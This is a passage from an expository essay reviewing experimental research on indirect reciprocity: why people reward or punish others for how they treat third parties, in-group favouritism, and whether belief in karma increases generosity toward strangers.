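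In this example, A also has some reason to excuse a justified refusal. If C was known to have helped others, only selfish people would refuse C, so A would estimate B's coefficient at 0. If C was known to have refused others, everyone with a coefficient of 0.3 would refuse too, so A would estimate it at 0.15. A would then think less badly of B without following any rule about whom one may refuse.

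Levine needed λ to explain the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the demand, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Most players demanded no more than $6, and responders often rejected greedier demands. If λ were 0, the rejections would show how spiteful people are. But the players making demands came from the same population, and people that spiteful should have demanded much more.

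If λ is positive, the model can explain the rejections while assuming less spite among responders, because a large demand makes the proposer look spiteful and so lowers the weight responders put on the proposer's payoff. Suppose the proposer demands $8, leaving $2 for the responder. The responder rejects if the weight on the proposer's payoff is below −0.25. With λ at 0, only people whose own coefficient is below −0.25 would reject. With λ at 0.5 and a proposer who seems to have a coefficient of −0.9, everyone with a coefficient below 0.075 would reject, including selfish people and some slightly kind ones.

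Levine used coefficients estimated from these choices and from the last round of another game to predict that game's earlier rounds, and the predictions were broadly right. But by these estimates most people are at least somewhat spiteful, which is hard to reconcile with the behavior of the Zurich donors. They helped recipients they knew nothing about in almost a third of cases, even when their own record was private.

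### What would tell the motives apart?

In Levine's model, A expects nothing from B and cares more about kind people. But A might also help B because B's conduct suggests that B will be a profitable partner. The table distinguishes these two motives.

| Situation | A cares about C | A cares more about kind people | A hopes to gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A already knows how B treats A | B's conduct toward C matters as much as before | It matters less, or not at all if A has nothing more to learn about B | It matters less, or not at all |
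| Somebody has made up C's loss | A treats B less harshly | No change | No change |
| A will never meet B but can still affect B's payoff | No change | No change | A stops responding to B's conduct |

If somebody else helps C after B refuses, that compensation makes no difference to an A who reads the refusal as a sign of how B would treat them, because the refusal is just as informative as before. It should matter to an A who cares about C's welfare, but not to one who thinks B deserves to suffer for refusing.

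### A coworker's wage

*How Altruistic Is Indirect Reciprocity?*, by the economists Johannes Becker, Daniel Hopp and Karolin Süß, reports a laboratory experiment that tested what happens when A knows how B treats A. An employer (B) pays one wage to a worker (A) and another to a coworker (C). The worker can then reward the employer by exerting effort, but the coworker can't respond. The researchers varied which wages the worker saw.

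When workers saw only the coworker's wage, they worked harder if it was higher. When they could also see their own wage, the coworker's wage had no effect on their effort. If workers had been rewarding the employer for the coworker's sake, a generous wage for the coworker should have raised their effort in both cases, because the coworker benefited equally. Becker and colleagues conclude that indirect reciprocity is a by-product of direct reciprocity and not an act of altruism.

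The result fits the signalling motive well, but the design leaves other explanations open. Unlike workers who see only the coworker's wage, workers who see both wages can compare them. A worker who is glad that the coworker earns a lot may also resent earning less, and the two feelings could cancel out.

The employer had also already paid the worker, even when the worker couldn't see how much, so the coworker's wage was a clue to how the worker had been treated. In the helping game, B has never done anything to A, so A has no hidden treatment to guess. And the coworker only received a larger or smaller payment, so a worker who ignores a coworker's low wage might still object if the employer took something from the coworker.

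Levine's model would also suggest some response, rather than none at all, because an employer who pays A well and C badly should look less kind than one who pays both well, unless A's own wage reveals everything about the employer's character. Workers seem to have cared about how the employer treated them rather than what kind of person the employer was. The economist Arjan Non assumes something similar in a model of pay, where some workers care more about an employer once they are convinced that the employer cares about them. A caring employer can convince them by offering relatively weak performance incentives and, usually, high expected pay.

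Customers of a hair salon in Hamburg behaved differently from these workers. In *Indirect Reciprocity and Charitable Giving*, a four-month field experiment, they left larger tips when the hairdresser was also collecting donations for a charity. They already knew how the hairdresser treated them, so they could learn little about that from the collection. But a request for donations may also put customers in a generous mood, or make them embarrassed to leave a small tip.

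### Rewards for people who can give nothing back

A should have no hope of gain if B cannot repay A. Fehrler and Przepiorka (2013), in *Charitable Giving as a Signal of Trustworthiness*, tested this with 112 people in Zurich. Half of them took A's role, and each decided how much of 16 Swiss francs to send to various kinds of partner. In one game the partner could send money back, and the experimenters tripled whatever the partner returned. In the other, the partner could only keep the money.

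Most partners had first been able to give 6 of their own 16 francs to a humanitarian charity, and 26 of 42 did so. Other partners had no such choice and simply started with 16 or 10 francs. Where partners could return nothing, donors received 1.96 francs more than people who had chosen not to donate. Comparisons with the partners who had no choice show where this difference came from:

- 0.86 francs went to donors because they had only 10 francs left.
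- 0.52 francs rewarded them for having donated.
- 0.59 francs were a penalty for those who could have donated and didn't.

More than half of the difference was therefore a response to what the partner had done, although A could not gain from it. When partners could return money, the difference between donors and non-donors rose to 2.45 francs. Fehrler and Przepiorka attribute about 0.45 francs of this to A's belief that donors would return more. Donors did return more than non-donors, although they had less money.

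Hope of gain therefore explains only a small part of the response. The rest could come from liking kind people or from concern for those the charity helps, and this experiment cannot separate the two.

Von Bieberstein, Essl and Friedrich (2021), in *Empathy*, removed the good deed. They asked 109 students in Bern to divide 10 francs between themselves and a stranger, then to answer an empathy questionnaire. The students next guessed how much people at each level of empathy had given. Finally, they decided how much of another 10 francs to give to a recipient at each level.

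| Recipient's empathy | Amount students thought such a person had given | Amount students gave to such a person |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| Low | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| Medium | 2.86 | 2.65 |
| High | 3.66 | 3.18 |
| Very high | 4.45 | 3.44 |

Students gave twice as much to the most empathetic recipients as to the least empathetic. They did not know of anyone the recipient had helped, so they could not have been grateful on anyone's behalf, and the recipient could not repay them. Levine's model predicts this preference. However, the students saw all five levels of empathy together and may have guessed that the researchers expected them to favour empathetic people.

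Empathy also predicts giving less well than the students believed. In this sample, more empathetic students did not give significantly more, and a meta-analysis that von Bieberstein and colleagues cite found a correlation of only about 0.12 between empathy and giving. People can reward signs of kindness even when those signs barely predict how someone will act.

People in all these experiments may have given partly to avoid looking mean. In *Rethinking Reciprocity*, Malmendier, te Velde and Weber (2014) let some participants avoid the decision to share, and many who would otherwise have shared did so. They avoided it about as often whether or not they had received a gift. Experimenters who ignore such pressure therefore overestimate how much people care about each other. Differences in giving between situations are more reliable. When Malmendier and colleagues estimated both motives together,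 most of the extra giving after a kindness still came from a wish to be kind in return. After an unkind act, though, people also felt less pressure to share. Some of the penalty for Zurich's non-donors may therefore have come from people who felt free to keep their money.

### Sparing an outsider

Evidence that people care about third parties comes from situations where they can harm one themselves. Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska created such a situation in an experiment with 258 people in Bonn, reported in Zhurakhovska's thesis. Pairs played a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player earned €5 if both cooperated and €2.45 if both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned €10 and left the cooperator with nothing. In most sessions, a third person who had no say in the game lost money if the players cooperated. Firms that cooperate to keep prices high harm their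 customers in much the same way.

In the first version, the outsider lost money if at least one player cooperated. The same people then played a second version with new partners, in which the outsider lost money only if both cooperated.

| Outsider's loss | Cooperation when one cooperator causes the loss | Cooperation when only two cooperators cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 50% | 50% |
| €0.30 | 35% | 21% |
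| €2.10 | 20% | 23% |
| €4.80 | 13% | 4% |

Players might have cooperated less only because they expected their partners to cooperate less. Engel and Zhurakhovska therefore paid players for accurate guesses about how many others had cooperated. After the researchers adjusted for these guesses, a loss of €4.80 still lowered cooperation by 32 percentage points in both versions. The 30-cent loss had a clear effect only in the second version, which may partly reflect the order in which people played.

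Since the outsider could neither reward the players nor identify them, this looks like real concern for the outsider. But many players defected in the second version, where cooperating with a partner who also cooperates gives the partner €5 and takes as little as €0.30 from the outsider. A player who weighed everyone's money equally would not have done this. The defectors may regard causing a loss as worse than withholding a gain, or they may have welcomed an excuse to defect, since it also earned them more.

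People may also avoid harming a third party to escape guilt, without caring much about how that person fares. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) describes a similar game in which a third party loses money if both players cooperate. The threat of this loss mainly affected women who were prone to guilt.

People do not always avoid harming outsiders. Zhurakhovska's thesis describes an earlier experiment by Engel and Bettina Rockenbach in which groups of four contributed repeatedly to a common pool. Group members contributed just as much when their contributions hurt three passive outsiders, and they seemed to want to keep earning more than the outsiders. In a bribery game by Klaus Abbink, the wish to repay a bribe outweighed concern for fairness toward the workers whom the bribe hurt.

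Experiments that induce empathy provide more direct evidence that concern for someone makes people help that person. Von Bieberstein and colleagues cite one in which participants who were led to feel empathy were willing to spend more time helping a person in need, and another in which such participants made larger gifts in a game like the one in Bern.

None of this shows that A will reward B for C's sake. The Bonn players chose how to treat C, which is B's role in the donation game, not A's. If A cares about C, A can usually do more for C by helping directly than by rewarding or refusing B.

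### Why do uninvolved people punish?

Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004) gave A the chance to penalise B for what B did to C. B could share 100 points with C, who had none. A had 50 points and could take three points from B for each point A spent. About 60% of people in A's role punished a B who gave less than half, and they spent more the less B gave. Everyone was anonymous and played once. Malmendier and colleagues describe such people as reciprocating on behalf of others, which assumes that they act for C.

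In another of Fehr and Fischbacher's games, A watched B and C play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both chose at the same time. When B defected, 46% of those in A's position punished B if C had cooperated, but only 21% did if C had also defected. B could not have known what C would do, so B's choice is the same evidence about B's character in both cases. If punishers were responding only to that evidence, they should have punished B equally often in both. They seem to have cared about what happened to C, or at least about the gap between B's earnings and C's, which some people will pay to reduce.

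Max Krasnow and colleagues (2016) found stronger support for the signalling motive. When third parties did not know how the offender would treat them, they took the mistreatment of somebody else as a sign that they would be mistreated too. The more strongly they believed this, the more they punished. When they did know, their punishment depended on that knowledge instead. Becker and colleagues' workers showed a similar pattern, although here the third parties were responding to bad conduct.

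Krasnow and colleagues argue that third-party punishment comes from a psychology that evolved to protect people's own interests. In a small community, somebody who robs a neighbour today may rob the observer tomorrow, so the observer can benefit from showing early that mistreatment has consequences. Punishers in an anonymous, one-off game gain no such benefit, but on this account they punish anyway because human minds evolved among people who would meet again.

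Levine's model has trouble explaining this kind of punishment. Giving up one point to take three from B is worthwhile only if A's weight on B's payoff is below −1/3. If λ is 0.5 and B is very spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.9, A would still punish only if A's own coefficient were below −0.05. Punishers would therefore have to be somewhat spiteful themselves, whereas if people punish out of concern for C, the most caring people should punish most. The model can much more easily explain why kind people stop helping B than why they give up points to hurt B.

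### Favouring one's own group

People also help members of their own group more than outsiders, even when researchers have just formed the groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference between two painters. They may care more about members of their own group. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi offered another explanation, bounded generalised reciprocity. In his account, people expect help to circulate within a group, so they expect other members to treat them well and want to remain in good standing. A can then use B's membership, like a record of B's past help, to judge how B is likely to treat A.

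Researchers can test this by varying who knows that two people belong to the same group. If A cares about fellow members, A should favour B whether or not B knows they share a group, but if A is concerned with standing in the group, A has less reason to favour B when B doesn't know. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune (2008) asked people to divide money with a recipient who could not respond. Participants gave more to members of their own group when both sides knew they shared a group, but not when only the giver knew.

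A meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined 212 estimates of how much people favour their own group. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with members of their own group, a small to medium difference. The difference was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's earnings depend on what the other does, and 0.19 in games where the recipient can only accept what the giver decides. It was also larger when both people knew they belonged to the same group. Most of the favouritism came from extra help for members of one's own group rather than from hostility to outsiders.

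Yamagishi's account explains why favouritism varies in this way. But people still favour group members who can do nothing in return, about half as strongly as in dilemmas, so what they expect from a partner is not the only cause. Some of this remaining favouritism may be a habit from settings where members did return help, and some may be concern for the recipient. It is also unclear why shared knowledge matters. A recipient who knows that A belongs to the same group may expect more from A, and A may give more to avoid disappointing them. A would then be responding to social pressure rather than expecting a return.

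### Sincere concern as a reliable sign

Levine did not explain why people care about each other, but suggested that the answer might lie in evolution. Fehrler and Przepiorka propose that sincere concern evolves more easily when observers take good deeds as signs of how they would be treated themselves.

Suppose B can help C at a loss of 1, and A will trust B more after seeing it, which is worth 0.4 to B. A selfish B won't help, because 0.4 is less than 1. But if B cares about C and gets satisfaction worth 0.7 from helping, the total is 1.1 and B helps. A can therefore conclude that people who help care about others and will probably treat A well too. Helping is a reliable sign of this only because the trust it earns is worth less than the loss. If A's trust were worth 1.2, selfish people would also help, and A couldn't tell them from people who care.

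However, satisfaction does not produce offspring, so the caring B still loses 0.6 in fitness, and reputation alone cannot explain why caring people exist. Fehrler and Przepiorka assume that something else keeps them in the population, such as help among relatives or competition between groups. These processes work if people who help are likely enough to benefit others like themselves. With b = 3 and c = 1, this tendency has to exceed 1/3, as in Hamilton's rule.

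Trust lowers that threshold. Suppose A sends B 1 unit and B returns 0.6, which grows to 1.8 on the way back. B gains 0.4 and A gains 0.8. This reduces B's loss from helping C from 1 to 0.6 and raises the total gain to others from 3 to 3.8, so the threshold falls from 33% to 16%.

Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) gave reputation and repeated dealings a larger role. Somebody who mistakes a lasting relationship for a single meeting may lose years of cooperation, whereas the opposite mistake wastes one act of help. Selection could therefore favour people who are generous even when a meeting looks like the last. Their concern could be sincere, with no calculation of the chance of a return, even though it evolved because help was usually returned. Fehrler and Przepiorka find this less plausible, because participants in experiments readily distinguish one-off games from repeated ones. The Zurich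 donors also adjusted, helping half as often when nobody could see their record, but they did not stop helping.

If either argument is right, the Bonn players and Becker's workers need not be different kinds of people. The players decided how to treat an outsider, and many chose not to cause a loss even though nobody would reward them. The workers decided how to respond to somebody else's treatment of a coworker, and used it only to judge how the employer had treated them. The same person can care about C when deciding how to treat C, and judge B by what B's conduct reveals. Judging B this way still benefits people who sincerely care about C, because sincere concern makes B's conduct a good guide to how B will treat others.

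## Does belief in karma make people treat strangers better?

People who believe in karma can expect a reward for helping a stranger even when no one else sees it, and nobody has to give anything up to provide that reward. Examples in White and Norenzayan's *Belief in Karma* include a quick recovery from illness, a job offer and a better rebirth.

Even a fairly weak belief in karma can be enough to make someone help. Suppose A gives up 1 by helping and thinks this will bring a benefit worth 3 with probability p. A should help if 3p > 1, which requires just over one-third confidence. Experience does little to correct such a belief. Someone who overestimates the number of discriminators eventually notices that help isn't being returned, but a karma believer can expect the return in a later life.

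Believers also don't need people to bear the burden of punishing wrongdoers, so they see no problem of second-order free riding. But they may leave too much to karma. In the five studies of *Outsourcing punishment to God*, religious people generally favoured more punishment, but those who believed in a powerful God who intervenes were less willing to punish at their own expense and supported state punishment less. Belief in karma may have a similar effect, since Goyal and Miller (2023) link it to less revenge and Zhou and colleagues (2024) to less punishment by third parties. If believers also helped wrongdoers, they would become unconditional helpers, whom defectors exploit in Nowak and Sigmund's model. Refusing help is different from revenge and punishment, though, so these findings don't show that believers help wrongdoers.

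### Why the belief could spread

If karma doesn't repay them, believers who help everyone do worse than people who accept help and give none. But a group of these believers still does better than a group in which nobody helps.

White and Norenzayan attribute belief in karma partly to a common intuition that misdeeds bring proportionate misfortune, and partly to a desire to see the world as orderly and controllable. French participants who denied that misdeeds cause misfortune still took longer to reject the connection when the misfortune was in proportion to the misdeed. Taiwanese students, for example, believed in karma more strongly after being reminded of their own mortality, which fits the desire for order and control.

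These tendencies are too widespread to explain why belief in karma varies so much between countries. On a five-point scale, it averages 3.69 in India, 2.71 in Canada and 2.74 in the United States. Hindus, Sikhs, Christians and Muslims in India all believe in karma more strongly than members of the same religions in Canada, so people seem to learn the belief from those around them as well as from religious doctrine. White's *The cognitive foundations and prosocial consequences of belief in karma and gods* also finds that cognitive tendencies and social learning together predict belief.

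People are especially likely to copy the majority, people of high status and people who act on what they profess. In one experiment that White and Norenzayan describe, participants bet on which news stories were true. Another player merely saying that a story was true had little influence on them, but they often followed when that player bet money on it. Giving food to monks or going on a long pilgrimage could persuade onlookers in the same way. A good deed might therefore win new believers even if it never benefits the person who does it.

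White and Norenzayan add that groups whose beliefs encouraged members to help strangers could grow larger and displace competing groups. Many small societies believe in rebirth but don't connect it to morality. They may think it depends on how someone dies or on the funeral rites. In the oldest Indian religious texts, karma referred to the effects of ritual acts. Indian traditions only gradually combined rebirth with the idea that moral conduct has consequences.

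The evidence for group competition comes mostly from research on gods who care about morality. In Austronesian societies, for example, belief in supernatural punishment came before increases in social complexity. White and Norenzayan acknowledge that researchers know much less about karma. They explain how the belief could spread despite the loss to believers, but there is little direct evidence that belief in karma helped groups grow.

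### Is karma a form of supernatural punishment?

Many researchers in this field argue that people cooperate because they fear supernatural punishment. In studies across many societies, people who believe in gods who punish immoral behaviour treat distant strangers of the same religion more fairly, while belief in a benevolent god isn't linked to fairer treatment. Believers expect karma to punish people too, but also to reward them, and most don't think of it as a person who watches them.

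In *Rewarding the good and punishing the bad*, Willard, Baimel and colleagues asked Chinese Singaporeans what karma was. Most believers, whatever their religion, described it as the consequences of a person's actions, and very few mentioned a god. Willard and colleagues compare karma to a set of accounts in which good deeds can offset bad ones. Nobody can erase bad karma the way the Christian God can forgive a sin outright, so a believer in karma who has done wrong has more reason to do good.

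They tested this by asking 582 people to judge characters who helped, gave, harmed or stole. About two thirds of the Christians and the non-religious said they believed in karma. Those who believed in karma expected deliberate good deeds to bring more good fortune than those who didn't. The differences for bad deeds were smaller and less certain. Buddhists also expected consequences more than Christians did when a character intended to do something good or bad but missed the opportunity. Other people can rarely reward or penalise intentions that are never carried out, so these expected consequences go beyond what reputation could produce.

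White and Norenzayan suggest that fear of punishment mainly stops people from breaking rules, whereas hope of reward encourages generosity that nobody can demand. The evidence on giving is mixed. Thinking about karma was more likely to increase giving among Hindus who said karma rewards generosity, but also among Americans who said it punishes greed. In early results from the same research, people who saw karma or God as more punitive did not give more. Karma counts as supernatural punishment if that term covers any expected consequence of one's conduct, but fear alone doesn't seem to explain its effect on generosity.

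### Giving after a reminder of karma

Most experiments on karma use the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. Suppose A has $10 and thinks about karma before deciding. A should give everything if A expects karma to return more than a dollar for every dollar given, and nothing if A expects less than a dollar. If A expects karma to reward only fair conduct, A should give half.

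A reminder of karma could also increase sharing without an expected reward, by bringing the norm of fairness to mind. A would again give half, but nonbelievers who know what karma means should do the same. Concern for the stranger (the altruism motive, with the recipient in C's place) gives A a reason to share, but no obvious reason to share more after thinking about karma, because the stranger benefits from the money as much as before.

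*Supernatural norm enforcement* (White, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports four such experiments with 3,591 participants. In most of them, people divided money anonymously several times, then did so again after being told to think about karma or God. Thinking about karma made people who believed in it less selfish, by similar amounts among Hindus, Buddhists, Christians and non-religious Americans. The effect was similar when one group got the reminder and a different group did not, so it did not depend on people comparing their own earlier and later choices.

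People who had kept most of the money at first moved toward an even split, while those who were already fair stayed where they were, although they could have given more. This is evidence against the idea that people expect karma to repay every dollar at a fixed rate. It fits both the idea that thinking about karma reminds people to be fair and the idea that people believe karma rewards fairness. Part of the pattern could be due to chance, because people who happen to give unusually little or unusually much at first tend to give closer to their usual amount the next time.

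Comparing believers with non-believers helps separate the two remaining explanations. Even people who deny that karma exists associate the word with rewards for generosity and punishment for greed. If the reminder only made people think about fairness, it should have affected non-believers as much as believers. White and Norenzayan report that it increased giving significantly more among believers. Reminders of God raised giving among people who believed in God, but either had no effect on non-believers or slightly reduced their giving. Both believers and non-believers could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, so guessing alone may not explain the difference.

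A meta-analysis of 93 studies, covering more than 11,000 people, found a similar difference. Reminders of religion made religious people more generous or cooperative by 0.38 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The estimate for non-believers was 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. Most of these studies used general religious words or settings rather than karma, and researchers still dispute how reliable the effect is.

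In White and colleagues' experiments with American adults, believers in karma who had not been reminded of it gave about as much as non-believers. The belief seems to affect anonymous giving mainly when something brings it to mind. In daily life, that might be a religious festival or a monk asking for food.

### Helping while waiting for news

People who hope for good luck may try to earn it by helping others. White and Norenzayan describe experiments in which Converse, Risen and Carter (2012) asked some Americans to write about something they wanted to turn out well, such as a medical procedure or a job interview, and others to write about their daily routine. Those who wrote about an uncertain outcome then helped more. At a job fair, job-seekers gave more to charity when reminded that their prospects were uncertain than when they felt secure, and those who donated then felt more optimistic.

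Banerjee and Bloom (2017) found a similar pattern in American children aged four to six. The children thought that giving stickers to another child would help them win a dice game, and were more willing to give when they felt less sure of winning. They did not think that throwing the stickers away would help, so they were not simply trying to gain luck by giving something up.

In these studies, people helped more when they were hoping for something, even though the norm of fairness applies just as much on an ordinary day. This suggests more directly than the dictator games do that people help because they expect a reward. Still, anxious people may help to feel better, and job-seekers worried about their future may feel more sympathy for people who need charity. The children's views about stickers are the clearest evidence of a bargain, because the children said which acts would improve their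 chances.

People can bargain in this way without believing in karma as a doctrine. Someone who would deny that the universe rewards good behavior and punishes bad may still want its favor before an operation.

### A null result in Mongolia

Berniūnas, Dranseika and Tserendamba (2019) found that reminders of karma did not raise generosity to strangers in Mongolia, where Buddhism is widespread. Willard and colleagues point out that participants in this study were already generous without a reminder. If reminders only bring selfish people up to the norm, there may have been little room for improvement. In a prominent failure to replicate the effect of religious reminders in general, people without a reminder were also generous, giving away 45% of their money on average. A reminder that moved everyone to an even split could have added only five percentage points.

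This explanation is plausible, but researchers offered it after seeing the results. A better test would use a situation in which Mongolian participants usually keep most of the money. If reminders still had no effect there, a high starting level of giving could not be the reason.

### Do karma believers deserve trust?

If believers expect karma to repay them, others might reasonably expect believers to behave well. *Belief in karma is associated with perceived (but not actual) trustworthiness* (Ong, Evans and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 333 American Christians and 350 partners recruited from the general public online. Each Christian decided whether to trust each of four partners, knowing whether the partner believed in karma and whether the partner was a Christian. A trusted partner could take 50 cents and leave the Christian 10 cents, or choose a more equal division that gave the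 Christian 30 cents.

| Partner | Share of first players who trusted the partner |
|---|---|
| Christian who believes in karma | 82.9% |
| Karma believer who is not a Christian | 74.8% |
| Christian who does not believe in karma | 67.3% |
| Neither | 42.0% |

First players trusted karma believers more whether or not they strongly believed in karma themselves, so they were not just favouring people who shared their belief. They may have expected believers to fear karmic punishment, or seen the belief as a sign of moral or religious values.

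Second players who believed in karma chose the fairer division 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With groups of this size, believers could plausibly have been anywhere from about 15 percentage points less likely to choose it to 6 points more likely. First players had wrongly expected believers to choose it about 28 points more often.

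Ong and colleagues suggest that believers may behave better only when they are thinking about karma. The second players had answered a single question about karma before the game, and nobody asked them to think about it while deciding. The result agrees with the American dictator games, in which belief without a reminder didn't predict generosity.

It also suggests another reason why people might say they believe in karma. If others trust believers more, even someone who doesn't believe can benefit from claiming to. But the claim takes no effort, so selfish people can make it as easily as kind ones. It is therefore very weak evidence that someone is kind, unlike a good deed that requires a sacrifice greater than the benefit of the trust it brings.

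### Reincarnation and ancestors in Singapore

Religious beliefs may also affect which strangers, relatives or fellow believers people feel they should help. Many Chinese Singaporeans combine Buddhism, Taoism or Christianity with the veneration of ancestors, who they believe watch over the family. In a second study with 830 people, Willard and colleagues reminded some participants of their ancestors and others of a moral afterlife, meaning heaven and hell for Christians and reincarnation for Buddhists and Taoists. The rest divided the money before answering any questions about religion.

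Participants divided an imaginary $100 between two people and said how other people would expect them to divide it. The table, calculated from Willard and colleagues' estimates, shows how the reminders changed the odds of a dollar going to a stranger in these expected divisions. A value of 1 means no change, and a value of 1.5 would raise an expected gift of $20 to about $27.

| Group and reminder | Stranger rather than oneself | Stranger rather than family |
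|---|---|---|
| Christians, heaven and hell | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Buddhists, reincarnation | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Taoists, reincarnation | 1.72 | 1.32 |
| Christians, ancestors | 1.84 | 1.28 |
| Buddhists, ancestors | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Taoists, ancestors | 1.67 | 1.22 |

Reminding Buddhists and Taoists of reincarnation made them think that others expected more generosity to strangers. They had started out perceiving weaker expectations than Christians did, and the reminder brought the groups to similar levels.

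Willard and colleagues predicted that reminders of ancestors would direct generosity toward family. These reminders did less for strangers among Buddhists than among Christians, and they made Taoists in particular more generous to relatives. But they did not shift money from strangers to family in any group, compared with no reminder. Christians responded even more strongly to reminders of ancestors than to reminders of heaven and hell. They often mentioned piety when explaining what ancestors reward, so the questions about ancestors may have reminded them of Christianity too.

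This study tests the norm explanation most directly, because participants reported what they thought others expected. It shows that religious reminders can change a perceived norm, and the amounts participants said they themselves would give changed in much the same way. It does not show that people expected to profit by following the norm. The money was also imaginary, and the reminder concerned reincarnation rather than karma itself.

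### Does the stranger deserve the flat tyre?

Someone who believes in karma may see a stranger's misfortune as a sign of past wrongdoing. A driver who would otherwise stop to help a stranger with a flat tyre, hoping to earn merit, might drive past, thinking the stranger must have done something to deserve it.

White and Norenzayan describe a study of this kind of inference, in which people read about a pedestrian hit by a car. When the researchers mentioned the victim's past misdeeds, Christians and Hindus were equally likely to say that the victim had brought on the accident. When the researchers mentioned none, Hindus still attributed the accident to past misdeeds, but Christians did not. Belief in earlier lives makes such blame hard to refute, because even a newborn could have done wrong in a previous life.

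Belief in karma can also make inequality look fair. Cotterill and colleagues (2014) found that Indians who believed more strongly in karma were less willing to help members of lower castes, even after the researchers adjusted for prejudice against them. This is a correlation, and people who want to preserve the caste system may adopt the belief because it justifies their position.

Researchers from the American dictator games and the Singapore project later ran three joint experiments with 6,049 people in India, Singapore and the United States. In the first, people who believed more strongly in karma were more likely to approve of some groups dominating others and to think that hard work brings success. In the United States they also saw inequality as less unfair, but in India and Singapore they saw it as more unfair and supported equality more.

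The other two experiments varied whether and why a recipient needed money. For example, one recipient had lost a job after making little effort, while another had worked hard but been laid off. A third kind was not in need. Participants decided three times how to share $100, then three more times after a reminder of karma. In the last experiment, a lottery paid some of them according to their choices, and the reminder concerned either their own karma or other people's. The table shows how much more they gave after the reminder.

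| Recipient | Imaginary money | Real money, own karma | Real money, others' karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| In need through no fault of their own | $3.76 | $4.77 | $3.30 |
| In need because of their own conduct | −$0.15 | −$0.41 | −$1.92 |
| Not in need | $2.27 | $1.12 | $1.03 |

Only the increases for blameless recipients were clearly different from zero across the three countries. Thinking about karma did not make people blame these recipients more, perhaps because the descriptions gave an obvious outside cause, which real misfortune often lacks. Preliminary evidence suggests that thinking about karma makes people look down on and distance themselves from apparently innocent victims of assaults and accidents.

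Since the reminder always came after the third decision, people might have changed how much they gave because they had more practice. Practice could affect the overall amounts, but it doesn't readily explain why only blameless recipients clearly received more.

Concern for the recipient explains a lot of the giving in these experiments, because people gave much more to those in need with or without a reminder of karma, but it doesn't explain what the reminder changed. In the imaginary-money experiment, each extra point of perceived need on a seven-point scale went with an extra $6.11 before the reminder and $4.72 after it. The corresponding amount for seeing the cause as outside the recipient's control rose from $3.59 to $5.17. The karma reminder made giving depend somewhat less on how badly the recipient needed money and more on whether the recipient was to blame.

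Hope of reward could produce the same shift. Participants thought they would earn the most merit by helping a blameless person in need, and they gave more where they expected more merit. However, in the imaginary-money experiment they rated the merit only after giving, so they may have been justifying decisions they had already made. If they mainly wanted merit for themselves, thinking about their own karma should have had a larger effect than thinking about other people's. Thinking about their own karma raised gifts to blameless recipients by $1.47 more, but the two effects were generally similar.

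The results for non-believers also suggest that hope of reward is not the whole explanation. In the United States, non-believers responded to the reminder much as believers did, unlike in White and colleagues' earlier experiments. Non-believers expected no karmic repayment, so the reminder may have influenced them by making them think about fairness and what the recipient deserved.
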